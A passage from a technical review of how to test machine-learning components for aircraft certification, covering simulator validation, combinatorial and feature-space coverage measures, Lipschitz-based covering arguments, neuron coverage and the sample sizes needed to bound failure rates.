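The synthetic images nearly tripled the score at night. Part of the gain may have come from the variety of airports, because the synthetic images showed ten times as many airports as the real ones. Chigot and colleagues give no night score for a detector trained on synthetic day images alone, which would help test this. A more elaborate method, which trains the model to represent real and synthetic runways similarly, reached 0.438 at night, hardly better than mixing the images. All the night scores remained well below the daytime ones, and the team needed real night images to measure the remaining gap.

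### What would justify testing in a simulator

An applicant needs stronger evidence that a simulator is accurate if it supplies test images as well as training images. Tests on real images will probably expose the simulator's errors, such as wrongly drawn runway lights, but tests on images from the same simulator may miss them.

*Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) is a set of guidelines for datasets by engineers from companies including Thales, Safran and the French railway SNCF. It makes a similar distinction, requiring strict representativeness only of the test data. It recommends validating the system on data from the actual "acquisition chain", meaning the sensors and processing that the product will use. If the data come from a different chain, engineers should estimate the effect of the difference. This is a large task for simulated data, because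 a simulator replaces the whole chain.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) reports that Xwing, a developer of autonomous cargo aircraft, used 5,000 synthetic images to train its runway detector, but took all 3,488 test images from real flights. The safety case still depends on the simulator, because Xwing's method for estimating how often the detector fails searches through simulated approaches. Durand and colleagues propose flying the small set of cases that the search selects, to see whether the real results match.

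It is not obvious what should count as a match between simulated and real tests. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests. A simulator that is too benign hides real failures, and one with misleading flaws creates false alarms. They conclude that reducing a difference between simulation and reality does not by itself show that the test verdicts agree. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), on simulated rain in driving tests, likewise separates whether engineers can measure the gap from whether it affects the test's conclusions.

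For a runway camera, engineers could record real approaches with the aircraft's exact position and attitude, recreate each picture in the simulator, and run the finished detector on both versions. They would have to compare the results pair by pair. Suppose the detector fails on 20 of 1,000 real pictures and on 20 of the 1,000 simulated copies, but never on both pictures in a pair. The failure rate would be 2% in both cases, yet none of the real failures would have shown up in simulation. The results would still agree for 96% of the pairs, because the detector succeeds on most pictures.

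Even when the verdicts agree, the model may have used different evidence. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, tested three driving models for this, using real street scenes and synthetic versions from ten image generators. For each picture, they searched for a small change to the pixels that would shift the model's output by a set amount, and mapped where the change fell. If the maps for the real and synthetic pictures differ, the model probably relied on different parts of the scene. Pictures that looked alike did not reliably have similar maps, and neither did pictures that produced similar outputs. When the researchers planted a difference of this kind, it showed up in the maps but not in the outputs.

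The maps are noisy, and Safaei and colleagues offer the method as a diagnostic, not as a safety certificate. For a runway detector, the method might show that the model used the runway's edges in the photograph but the unnaturally even grass in the simulated copy. That would give the applicant reason to distrust the simulator even if the detector placed every box correctly.

Such comparisons support the simulator only in conditions for which there are real pictures. Pairs from sunny days do not show that it draws wet tarmac at night correctly, so the applicant needs some real pictures of each condition it wants to test in simulation. Collecting them is expensive but possible for night landings. It may not be possible for an aircraft that is dangerously low and off course, in which case the applicant can check the simulator only in the nearest conditions that are safe to fly. This makes a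 simulator hardest to check at the limits of the flight envelope, where EASA suggests adding synthetic test data.

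## How can coverage of combinations of conditions be measured?

To find combinations that a test dataset lacks, such as fog at night on a wet runway, engineers divide the range of each operating parameter into intervals. A combination of one interval from each parameter is a cell, such as "1 to 1.5 nautical miles away, sun 5° to 20° up, light rain". Engineers assign every test image to its cell. Coverage is the percentage of cells that contain at least one image, so if 60 of 80 cells do, coverage is 75%.

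To do this, they need to know the value of every parameter for every image, which is often a problem with real footage.

### How quickly the number of combinations grows

Ten parameters with five intervals each form 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cells. The roughly 110,000 images in *LARD 2.0* would fill about 1.1% of them if each image fell in a different cell.

Engineers can check smaller combinations instead. Pairwise coverage is the share of all combinations of two intervals from different parameters that appear in at least one image. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of intervals, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. Each image has a value for all ten parameters, so it covers 45 of these combinations.

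Higher-order coverage applies the same idea to three or more parameters at a time. If each of n parameters has v intervals, there are n! / (t! (n − t)!) × vᵗ combinations of intervals for t parameters at a time.

| Parameters combined | Combinations to cover | Covered by one image | Images needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 1,125 | 45 | 25 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 120 | 125 |
| 4 | 131,250 | 210 | 625 |
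| All 10 | 9,765,625 | 1 | 9,765,625 |

These minimums apply only if the team can choose the conditions for each image. Images from ordinary flights repeat common combinations many times, so a dataset built from them needs far more images.

The evaluation by pairs that EASA's objective LM-16 calls for can miss a dangerous combination of three conditions. Suppose a runway camera has only three operating parameters with two values each, and the test dataset contains four images:

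| Image | Sun | Runway | Markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Dry | Fresh |
| B | High | Wet | Worn |
| C | Low | Dry | Worn |
| D | Low | Wet | Fresh |

The four images cover every pair of conditions, so pairwise coverage is 12 out of 12. For example, low sun appears with a wet runway in image D and with worn markings in image C, and a wet runway appears with worn markings in image B. But no image shows all three together, when glare from the water could hide the remaining paint. Adding more images with the same four combinations wouldn't change that. Counting whole cells reveals the gap, because only four of the eight contain an image.

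### Removing cells that need no test

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) set the stricter target of filling every cell left after removing those they consider impossible or harmless. They report that EASA and Collins Aerospace proposed a similar check in 2023, but used an example with only two parameters and judged the result by eye.

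The method first groups related parameters. The type and intensity of precipitation, for instance, could become one parameter. Grouping can hide important differences; a group called "light precipitation" would include both drizzle and light snow, although only the snow covers markings. Stefani and colleagues therefore suggest temporarily splitting a group to see whether the system behaves differently across the conditions in it.

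Next, engineers examine how the remaining parameters depend on one another. Some dependencies are deterministic, meaning that physics or geometry fixes them. For example, date, time and latitude determine the height of the sun. Others, such as the link between rain and visibility, are stochastic, and engineers can only estimate them from data.

Engineers may remove cells that physics or geometry makes impossible. A statistical estimate can only show that a cell is rare, so they may remove it on that basis only if the authority accepts that some rare combinations will go untested. Otherwise the cell stays on the list, though the estimate can help them decide which cells to fill first. Engineers also remove combinations that they judge irrelevant to safety, and keep any they are unsure about.

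The engineers then divide the remaining space into intervals, which should be narrower where a parameter has more influence on safety. For a runway camera, they might use shorter distance intervals close to the runway. The parameters must have a numerical scale or at least a natural order. "Time of day" can become a range of brightness, but the type of runway marking has no natural order. Stefani and colleagues leave such purely categorical parameters for separate treatment.

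Finally, software counts the filled cells and lists the empty ones. The team creates a test for each empty cell and repeats the count until no cell is empty.

### The method applied to collision avoidance

Stefani and colleagues tried this on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its neural networks take five inputs: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. The team's intervals produce 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells.

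They reduced two of these parameters to a single value each, because the previous advice doesn't describe where the aircraft are and the intruder always flew level in their simulations. This left 192,000 cells, 99.7% fewer than before, but the coverage result therefore doesn't apply to intruders that climb or descend.

Two constraints then removed another 60.2%, leaving 76,416 cells. The first limits the difference in altitude. The team's own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, and a near mid-air collision requires a vertical separation of less than 100 feet. With τ seconds left, the aircraft can therefore get that close only if their altitudes differ by no more than 100 + 53τ feet. At 10 seconds, the limit is about 630 feet. The second removes every cell in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically.

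The altitude limit is based on physics, but by itself it removes only about 20% of the cells. Most of the reduction comes from the rule about aircraft moving apart, which is harder to defend. For example, the rule removes the state in which the team's aircraft is 50 feet below the intruder and descending at 300 feet per minute, 2 seconds before their closest approach. The aircraft are moving apart, but their separation at closest approach will be only 60 feet, which is still a near collision. The rule also removes states in which the system could cause a collision by issuing a wrong climb instruction to a descending aircraft. These cases suggest that the reduction discards some safety-relevant combinations, although Stefani and colleagues write that it discards none.

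The team had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, which had not been designed to achieve coverage. These rows filled only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%. After the constraints were applied, they filled 2,001 of 76,416, or 2.62%. The percentage fell because the constraints removed more than two-thirds of the filled cells. The remaining 74,415 cells are uncovered, and engineers can turn each into a new simulation.

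The trial divided each parameter into intervals of equal width and did not use grouping or stochastic dependencies, so the techniques intended for larger problems are untested.

Collision avoidance is also far simpler than vision. These networks receive only five numbers, so two states in the same cell are nearly the same input. A camera image has about a million pixels, and ten operating parameters describe only a small part of what it shows. Starting a simulated encounter in a chosen cell is also much easier than arranging a real approach with low sun, a wet runway and worn markings.

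### Why proportions come before combinations

In the companion paper from August 2026, Stefani and colleagues check representativeness before completeness. They start with a target distribution for each parameter, preferably from real operations. If there are no suitable records, they fall back on a reference simulation or, failing that, a physically reasonable assumption, and finally on expert knowledge or a standard. If none of these is available, they mark the parameter as undefined.

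They compare the dataset with the target using two measures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) is the share of the data that should be in interval x and Q(x) is the share that is. It is zero when the two distributions match, and grows quickly when the dataset has almost nothing in an interval where the target expects data. Cramér's V can be written as

V = √(Σ (Q(x) − P(x))² / P(x)).

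Cramér's V is derived from the chi-squared test, one of the methods that EASA suggests. The test checks whether a difference is larger than chance would explain, and with nearly two million rows, even a trivial difference meets that standard. The test rejected a parameter whose distribution was almost perfectly uniform, as it was meant to be, so the team used V, which measures the size of the difference regardless of the amount of data.

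Stefani and colleagues call a result "good" or better if D is below 0.15 and V is below 0.20. These are their own guidance values, not regulatory limits. They also require every interval to contain data before either measure counts. Without this requirement, a dataset with no night images could be rated "good" even if 1% of landings should be at night. D would be about 0.08 and V about 0.10. (The team treats an empty interval as holding one millionth of the data, to keep D finite.)

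The table shows some of the results for VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart.

| Parameter | Intervals filled | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until closest | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Difference in altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own vertical speed | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Direction to the intruder | 99.41% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
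| Relative heading | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |

Taken one at a time, the three vertical parameters look well covered, even though the same simulations had filled only 3.36% of the cells in the earlier study. (The two studies use different ranges and intervals.)

The altitude data fill most of the intervals but are concentrated within 500 feet of zero, while the target spreads over 2,800 feet in each direction. The target may need correcting, rather than the data. The team chose it using expert judgement and acknowledges that realistic encounters cluster at small differences in altitude. A poor score only shows that the dataset and the target differ, so the target needs separate evidence to support it.

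Checking proportions before completeness mainly saves work, because the images added to correct the proportions may also fill some of the empty cells. The reason given for this order is that correcting proportions requires new data, which changes the mix of combinations and makes an earlier completeness check out of date. That is only partly convincing, because adding images cannot empty a full cell, so a dataset that had passed the completeness check would still pass.

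The larger problem is that adding images to fill empty cells can distort the dataset's proportions again. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images, in which 1% show night landings, the correct share, and 200 night-time combinations are missing. Adding one image of each raises the share of night images to 2.9%, and V is still "good" at 0.195. Adding ten of each raises the share to 17.5%, and V rises to 1.66, which fails. An applicant could avoid this by keeping the added images in a separate part of the test dataset and reporting their results separately.

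### What the MLEAP project found with images

Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out EASA's MLEAP research project from May 2022 to May 2024, with €1.475 million of EU funding. According to slides from EASA (2024), the team discussed more than 80 methods for assessing completeness and representativeness and selected about 20 for testing. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports the results in detail.

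One method, a form of cell counting, starts with broad descriptions such as "night" and adds conditions one at a time. If there are too few night images, it reports "night" instead of listing every combination that includes it. In recordings of air traffic control, it found too few women with certain accents. The team could make little use of it on their aircraft photographs because these came with little information about the conditions in which they were taken.

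Those photographs show dents and lightning damage on aircraft. They include 5,225 images of dents but only 37 of lightning damage, three of which are in the test dataset. The team tried several methods that work on the pixels or on the trained model.

Principal component analysis reduces each image to a few numbers, so a whole dataset can be plotted on a chart where gaps are visible. The consortium cropped the photographs to the damaged areas and padded the crops to the same size, so padding typically made up about 75% of each picture. It then added altered copies of the photographs, including 20 for each original photograph of lightning damage. The points for lightning damage then filled much more of the chart, which the consortium took as a sign that the dataset was more complete. But none of the copies shows a new lightning strike, so a fuller chart is weak evidence that the dataset covers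 more kinds of damage. For dents, the copies changed the pattern so much that the dataset may have become less representative.

Entropy measures how varied the pixel values in an image are. The photographs averaged about 7, which the consortium considered low because it had calculated theoretical maximums of about 20 and 24 from the number of pixels. But if the entropy was calculated from ordinary greyscale images with 256 levels of brightness, the maximum is log₂ 256 = 8, which is consistent with the highest values being just under 8. The photographs would then be close to the maximum, and the gap between their average and the consortium's maximums would have no bearing on how simple the images are.

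The team also recorded which neurons in the damage detector responded to the test images. The consortium took the results for lightning as a hint that the data were representative, but those results came from three images, which can hardly support that. Another set of measures, designed for models that sort images into classes, was inconclusive on a model that locates damage.

Cleanlab, an off-the-shelf tool, gave more practical results. It marked 7.7% of the dent images in the training data as blurred and 3.9% as near-duplicates. An applicant would want to know this before counting images. It also flagged three possible labelling errors, but all three were false alarms.

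Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude in *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, that the methods give "fuzzy" information and that most were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness. The MLEAP Consortium advises combining several methods, using some before training and others after. For images, these methods can point an expert to duplicates or an unusual cluster, but none produced a figure that an applicant could give an authority as proof of coverage.

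### What a score of 100% means

A score of 100% means that the test dataset contains at least one example from every cell on the list. The list depends on the parameters the team chose, how it divided them and what it removed, so the score can be 100% even if the team left out a parameter such as snow.

Wide intervals can also hide gaps. With three parameters divided into two intervals each, eight well-chosen images fill all eight cells. If the team divides each parameter into four intervals instead, the same images fill eight of 64 cells, or 12.5%.

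The score also doesn't depend on what the model did. If a runway detector missed the runway in every test image, the coverage score would be the same. Stefani and colleagues compare filling a cell to only running the faulty code in a test of conventional software. To reveal the fault, the test must also make it cause an error, and that error must reach the output.

An applicant who reports 100% coverage should also report the intervals, the reason for removing each group of cells, and the number of images and failures in each cell. A reviewer can then see, for instance, that the detector missed the runway in the only image with low sun, a wet runway and worn markings.

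## How densely must the test images sample each condition?

A full cell contains at least one test image, but in operation the aircraft can be anywhere in the cell. A detector that draws a good box around a runway 1.2 nautical miles away may still draw a bad one at 1.3 if its error can change quickly between those distances. If engineers know an upper limit on how fast the error can change, they can calculate how close together the test images must be.

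### The covering argument

Let x be an operating point, meaning one value for each operating parameter, with every parameter rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The distance between two operating points is the largest difference between them in any one parameter. The argument needs four more symbols:

- e(x) is the model's error at x, for example how many pixels the worst side of the box is off.
- T is the tolerance, the largest error that the requirement allows.
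- L limits the rate of change. Between any two operating points, the error changes by at most L times their distance. (Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant.)
- ε is the spacing. Every operating point has a test point no further than ε away.

Take any operating point x and the test point t nearest to it. The error at x can exceed the error at t by at most Lε. If every test point passes with a margin of at least Lε, then e(t) ≤ T − Lε, and so

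e(x) ≤ e(t) + Lε ≤ T.

Since x could be any operating point, the tolerance holds everywhere, including at points that nobody tested.

Suppose the tolerance is 5 pixels, L is 40 pixels per unit of distance and ε is 0.05. The margin must then be at least 2 pixels, so the error at each test point can be at most 3 pixels. A test point with an error of 4 pixels meets the requirement, but its margin of 1 pixel covers a distance of only 0.025, so engineers need more images around it.

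L has to allow for changes in the correct answer as well as in the model's output. If the aircraft moves and the model's box stays where it was, the error changes even though the output doesn't.

The number of images follows from ε. Each test point covers a tenth of the range, 0.05 on either side, so each parameter needs ten values: 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The team then needs an image for every combination.

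| Parameters | Images if ε = 0.05 | Images if ε = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 400 |
| 6 | 1 million | 64 million |
| 10 | 10 billion | about 10 trillion |

The team has to halve ε if L is twice as large as expected or the margin is half as large. With ten parameters, halving ε multiplies the number of images by 1,024.

The roughly 110,000 images in *LARD 2.0* would be enough for a grid with six values for each of the six position and attitude parameters, giving an ε of about 0.083. With ten parameters, they would allow only three values each, and ε would be about 0.17.

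Choosing a better scale can greatly reduce the number of test images needed. If the distance to the runway runs from 280 to 6,000 metres, a step of 0.05 on a linear scale from 0 to 1 is 286 metres. Moving back by one step halves the runway's width in the picture at the near end, but narrows it by only 5% at the far end. On a logarithmic scale, each step of 0.05 multiplies the distance by about 1.17, so the picture changes at a similar rate throughout and a smaller L may be enough.

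### Finding a limit on the error

Engineers can calculate an upper limit on how much a neural network amplifies the difference between two inputs by multiplying the limits for its layers. If each of 20 layers can at most double the difference, the network can multiply it by at most 2²⁰, or about a million. That limit is valid but far too large to be useful. The network may amplify differences much less in practice, but the argument holds only with a proven limit.

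Measurements can't establish an upper bound on L, the maximum rate at which the error can change. Engineers can compare neighbouring test points to find the steepest change in their sample, but this shows only that L is at least that large. They can still use the result to detect an assumed value of L that is too low. Suppose the team assumes that L is 40 pixels per unit, and two test points 0.1 units apart have errors of 1 and 8 pixels. The error has changed at a rate of 70 pixels per unit, so the assumption is false.

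Some systems have no finite L. The runway detector that Durand and colleagues describe discards any box with a confidence score below 0.7. If the score drops from 0.701 to 0.699, the detector discards a good box, however small the change in the image. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) makes the same point about a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. Its output has an infinite slope at any sharp border between two classes. For the runway detector, engineers could apply the covering argument to the confidence score instead, and require test images to score well above 0.7.

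Engineers can also build the limit into the network. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses networks in which no layer can increase the difference between two inputs, so the network as a whole can't either. But the paper argues that learning a robust classifier, whose answers survive small changes to the input, takes more data than learning a merely accurate one, even where a robust one exists. The built-in limit also applies to changes in the pixels, and moving the aircraft slightly can turn pixels at the runway's edge from grey to green. L can therefore still be large when engineers measure distance in operating parameters.

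### Two pictures from the same operating point

The argument also depends on the false assumption that the operating parameters determine the error. Clouds, worn paint, dirt on the lens and nearby buildings change the picture too. The model may find the runway in one picture and miss it in another that has identical values for every listed parameter, and no value of L allows for a difference in error when the distance between the pictures is zero.

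A team could hold everything else fixed in a simulator, but the images would then cover only one scene. Adding cloud, paint, dirt and buildings would increase the number of parameters from six to ten and the number of images from a million to ten billion. A single parameter for buildings would still describe a skyline poorly.

The remaining option is to treat the image itself as the operating point, since the image is all the model receives. But a grid with two brightness values for each pixel of a 1,024 by 1,024 image has 2^1,048,576 points, and nearly all of those images would be noise. The team would need to limit coverage to realistic images, and nobody has a description of that set from which to calculate ε.

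### What counts as a nearby image

Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two pictures should get the same answer. The Euclidean distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of their squared pixel differences. If a vehicle on the runway changes 20 pixels by 100 grey levels each, the distance is √(20 × 100²), or about 447. Brightening all 1,048,576 pixels by one grey level, which nobody would notice, gives a distance of √1,048,576 = 1,024. By this measure, the picture with the vehicle is much closer to the original than the brightened one.

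Researchers therefore often measure distance in a feature space. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns each image into a list of several hundred numbers, and images with similar content should get similar lists. Two widely used encoders are CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs, and DINO, which learned from images alone.

An encoder can produce nearly the same list of numbers for images that differ in a way that matters. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) tested CLIP and DINO on images that each showed a different letter or digit. The average similarity between the lists for different images was 0.713 for CLIP and 0.877 for DINO, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. The two encoders' scales may not be strictly comparable, but a team that relied on DINO to check for variety in painted runway numbers would have reason to doubt the result.

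The choice of encoder can also reverse a comparison. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) measured how far synthetic pictures of bad conditions lay from real ones. Pictures from OpenAI's image generator were closer than those from Qwen's when measured with CLIP (46.5 against 53.7), but further away when measured with DINOv3 (96.8 against 85.4). A jury of AI models rated Qwen's pictures more convincing. An applicant who could choose the encoder after seeing such results could pick whichever one gave the better score.

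Using the detector's own internal features avoids that choice, but those features may not capture differences that matter. If the detector does not respond to the cross painted on a closed runway, pictures of the open and the closed runway will have almost the same features, so the detector will give the same answer for both and be wrong about one of them.

### Coverage in feature space

Even without a guarantee, a feature space can help a team find thinly covered conditions. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) measures density using the smallest sphere around each test image that contains 20 neighbours. The spheres are larger where images are sparser. The paper also divides the space into bins and calculates the share that contain images.

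The team applied this to wildlife photographs and street scenes with too few night images. An AI model that matches pictures to text labelled each image "day" or "night", and a generator turned day images into night ones without moving the objects. The team added the new images only to the test datasets. The enlarged test datasets made it easier to distinguish models trained on night images from models trained without them, which is a more relevant result than a smaller radius.

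The method is limited as a check on completeness because someone has to think of "night" before the software can look for it, and the generator needed real night images to learn from. The radius also differs from ε because it starts from existing images, whereas ε starts from every operating point, including those without images. Twenty-one consecutive frames of one approach would have tiny spheres, and a dataset without snow would have no large sphere to reveal the gap.

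*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) comes closer by proposing to check whether simulated traffic scenarios exist in every region of the feature space where recorded ones are dense. This would reveal common situations that the simulations lack, but it would leave out rare ones because they fall below the density threshold.

Stefani and colleagues review geometric measures of coverage, including one that places a sphere of fixed radius around every sample, much as the covering argument does. Depending on the radius, the resulting coverage can exceed 100%, presumably because overlapping spheres are counted twice. A measure based on smooth density estimates scaled better to many dimensions and could locate thin regions. Engineers can't use either type of measure alone to determine what radius or density is enough, since that depends on L.

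Durand and colleagues propose checking test datasets with both R², a standard measure of how well a model fits its data, and S², which the FAA introduced to measure whether data cover a model's operating range. The work on S² so far applies only to a single neuron without an activation function, which is just a weighted sum of its inputs. The output of such a neuron changes at the same rate everywhere, and engineers can calculate that rate from the weights, but a runway detector has millions of weights and its output does not change at a constant rate. The team also recommends a "distribution discriminator" from a study by EASA and Daedalean, but reports no value for S² or the discriminator on its own runway images.

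### Cells smaller than the gap between classes

For classifiers, engineers can try to get the spacing from the data. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call a dataset r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. They measure distance as the largest difference in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart. This is almost seven times the change that researchers usually allow when they try to fool a model on this dataset.

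Separation leads to a local version of the covering argument. Suppose each class's score changes by at most L = 1/r per unit of distance, and the right class leads by at least 2 on some image. Within a distance r of that image, no score can change by more than 1, so no other class can score higher. Yang and colleagues prove that such a classifier exists for any r-separated data. But their construction uses the distance to every image that could belong to each class, which no developer has. Networks trained with existing methods fell well short of such a classifier.

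They also measured only the images in the datasets. In a collection of 73,257 images of house numbers, the separation rose to 0.094 only after they set aside three images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. They suggest that images of different classes that are very close together are too rare to appear in the test sets. That is reassuring for average accuracy, but much less so for a safety case. For runways, the separation may be almost zero, because a closure cross seen from far away hardly changes the image.

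Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use separation to set the size of cells. If cells are smaller than r, every point in a cell should have the same right answer. They estimate the model's error rate in each cell, weight it by how often inputs will fall in that cell during operation, and add up the results. In an example with two input numbers, r was about 0.004, which gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. The same spacing with six input numbers would give about 240 trillion cells.

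Most small cells contain no data, so nobody knows the right answer in them. Zhao and colleagues run the model on random points in each empty cell and take its most common answer as correct, assuming that the model does better than random guessing in every cell. A model that gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell therefore gets a perfect score there.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), an extended version of the work, gives figures for the two-number example. The method estimated an error rate of 0.49%, while the model got 1.8% of the test data wrong. The paper attributes the difference to the model's robustness. But if the test data reflect operation, both figures estimate the error rate in operation, and robustness does not adequately explain why the method's estimate is lower. The voting rule may be part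 of the reason.

For images, the extended version first compresses each picture to 8 or 16 numbers. Even then there are too many cells to examine, so it examines small regions around a sample of existing images. This makes the calculation feasible, but it leaves out the empty space between images that the cells were meant to cover.

### What neuron coverage measures

Another approach measures how much of the network the test images activate, rather than the distance between them. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image. The 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Some later measures divide each neuron's output range into sections and count how many the tests reach. Another, surprise coverage, compares the pattern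 of neuron outputs with the patterns seen in training.

An applicant could easily produce such figures. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that calculates six of these measures, and applies them to TaxiNet, a network for guiding aircraft on the ground. It is harder to say what a high score would prove.

Coverage measures for deep learning models prove little so far. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers on such methods, along with 19 empirical studies. One study found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and the error rate on natural images. Tests with high coverage had found many errors mainly because their creators had altered the images to fool the model. In another study, surprise coverage rose with the number of errors in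 a test set but hardly responded to the number of classes, while the reverse was true of simple neuron coverage.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared neuron coverage with geometric diversity, which measures how widely the images are spread in a feature space. The researchers drew 60 random test sets of each size and counted the faults that each set revealed, treating a group of similar errors as one fault. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the number of faults for two networks.

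| Images per set | Diversity, CIFAR-10 | Neuron coverage, CIFAR-10 | Diversity, MNIST | Neuron coverage, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 | −0.22 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| 200 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Diversity is the more consistent guide, since only the last two MNIST figures for neuron coverage were statistically significant. Even so, a correlation of 0.3 means that diversity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. A team could reasonably use it to choose which images to label first, but it would be weak evidence that a test dataset is sufficient.

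More elaborate measures can fall when a team adds tests. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined a leading one, Neural Coverage, which rises with the spread of the neurons' outputs. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the spread (the variance) is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The inventors ignore any test that would lower the score, but the result then varies with the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in the experiments. The measure also has no maximum, so a team can't tell from it when to stop testing.

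### Where close spacing does give a guarantee

The covering argument is practical when a network has few inputs and the team can find the right answer for each combination of their values. Networks for collision avoidance meet both conditions. In the version that the MLEAP Consortium studied, the network's task is to reproduce a set of lookup tables, so engineers can check every entry without accounting for visual conditions such as clouds or paint. A grid with ten values for each of five inputs has only 100,000 points, which a computer can check quickly.

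Engineers can sometimes use a proof instead of L for the inputs between grid points. A formal verifier is software that proves a property for every input in a region, or finds an input that violates it. Durand and colleagues report that researchers have used such tools successfully on collision avoidance, but that the tools are slow and work only on small networks of a simple type. If the verified regions together cover the whole input space, the property is guaranteed for every input.

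For a camera, a verified region usually contains all images that differ from one test image by at most a small amount in each pixel. A proof for that region can show that slight sensor noise won't make the detector lose the runway. It doesn't cover the same runway in different light, because a change in brightness alters every pixel by more than the region allows.

With the scene fixed, engineers can still study one or two parameters closely. Durand and colleagues do this for distance and descent angle, using Xwing's search through simulated approaches. The search uses the results so far to choose each new test and concentrates on the border between success and failure. After 33 rounds, the estimated failure rate was 0.58%, far above the permitted 0.01%, and the team noted that an applicant could meet the requirement by using the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway. The search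 fits a smooth surface to the results, so it could miss a narrow band of failures between two tested distances. Engineers could look for one with little extra effort by adding a few tests at randomly chosen distances.

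## What does performance on a finite test set show about real operation?

Engineers can estimate how often a system will fail in real operation by drawing enough tests at random from that operation. Unlike the covering argument, this method doesn't assume a limit on how fast the error can change, and the number of tests it needs doesn't grow with the number of operating parameters. Random sampling also reaches conditions that nobody listed. For example, if 2% of approaches end at a snow-covered runway, about 2% of a large sample will too.

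The failure rate on a test set is an average, so a detector with a rate of only 2% could still fail on every snow-covered runway.

A random sample is also hard to get. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) that conditions that are each rare can together make up too large a share of driving to ignore, and that collected data may miss some of them entirely. A team testing a landing aid could pick flights at random from the schedule and keep every approach, including those recorded with a dirty lens. If the team recorded only when a test crew was free, the sample would probably include too many flights from sunny weekdays.

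### How many successes are enough?

Suppose the system fails on a share p of all approaches, and engineers test n approaches chosen independently. The chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is a rounded value of −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

| Failure rate to support | Successes needed, with no failures |
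|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

If the team decides beforehand to tolerate one failure, it needs about 4,740 approaches instead of 2,995. If it retrains the model after a failure, it must start counting again because the model is new. A system that fails on 1 approach in 10,000, a tenth of the failure rate the test is meant to support, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 approaches and so not passing the test.

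In Durand and colleagues' example, the runway detector may fail on at most 1 approach in 10,000. Xwing's cargo airline operated more than 400 flights a week, so collecting the 29,956 approaches needed to support that rate would take up to 75 weeks. Supporting a rate of 1 in a billion would take more than 140,000 years at 400 flights a week. The real test images came from nine flights. If each flight provided one approach and the detector succeeded on all nine, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 28%.

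According to EASA, safety assessments of conventional aircraft software usually rely on a disciplined development process to keep errors rare, rather than assigning the software a failure probability. When the safety assessment of a learned component is quantitative, however, the agency wants the applicant to use performance metrics to make a conservative estimate of the probability of each kind of failure.

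### From images to flight hours

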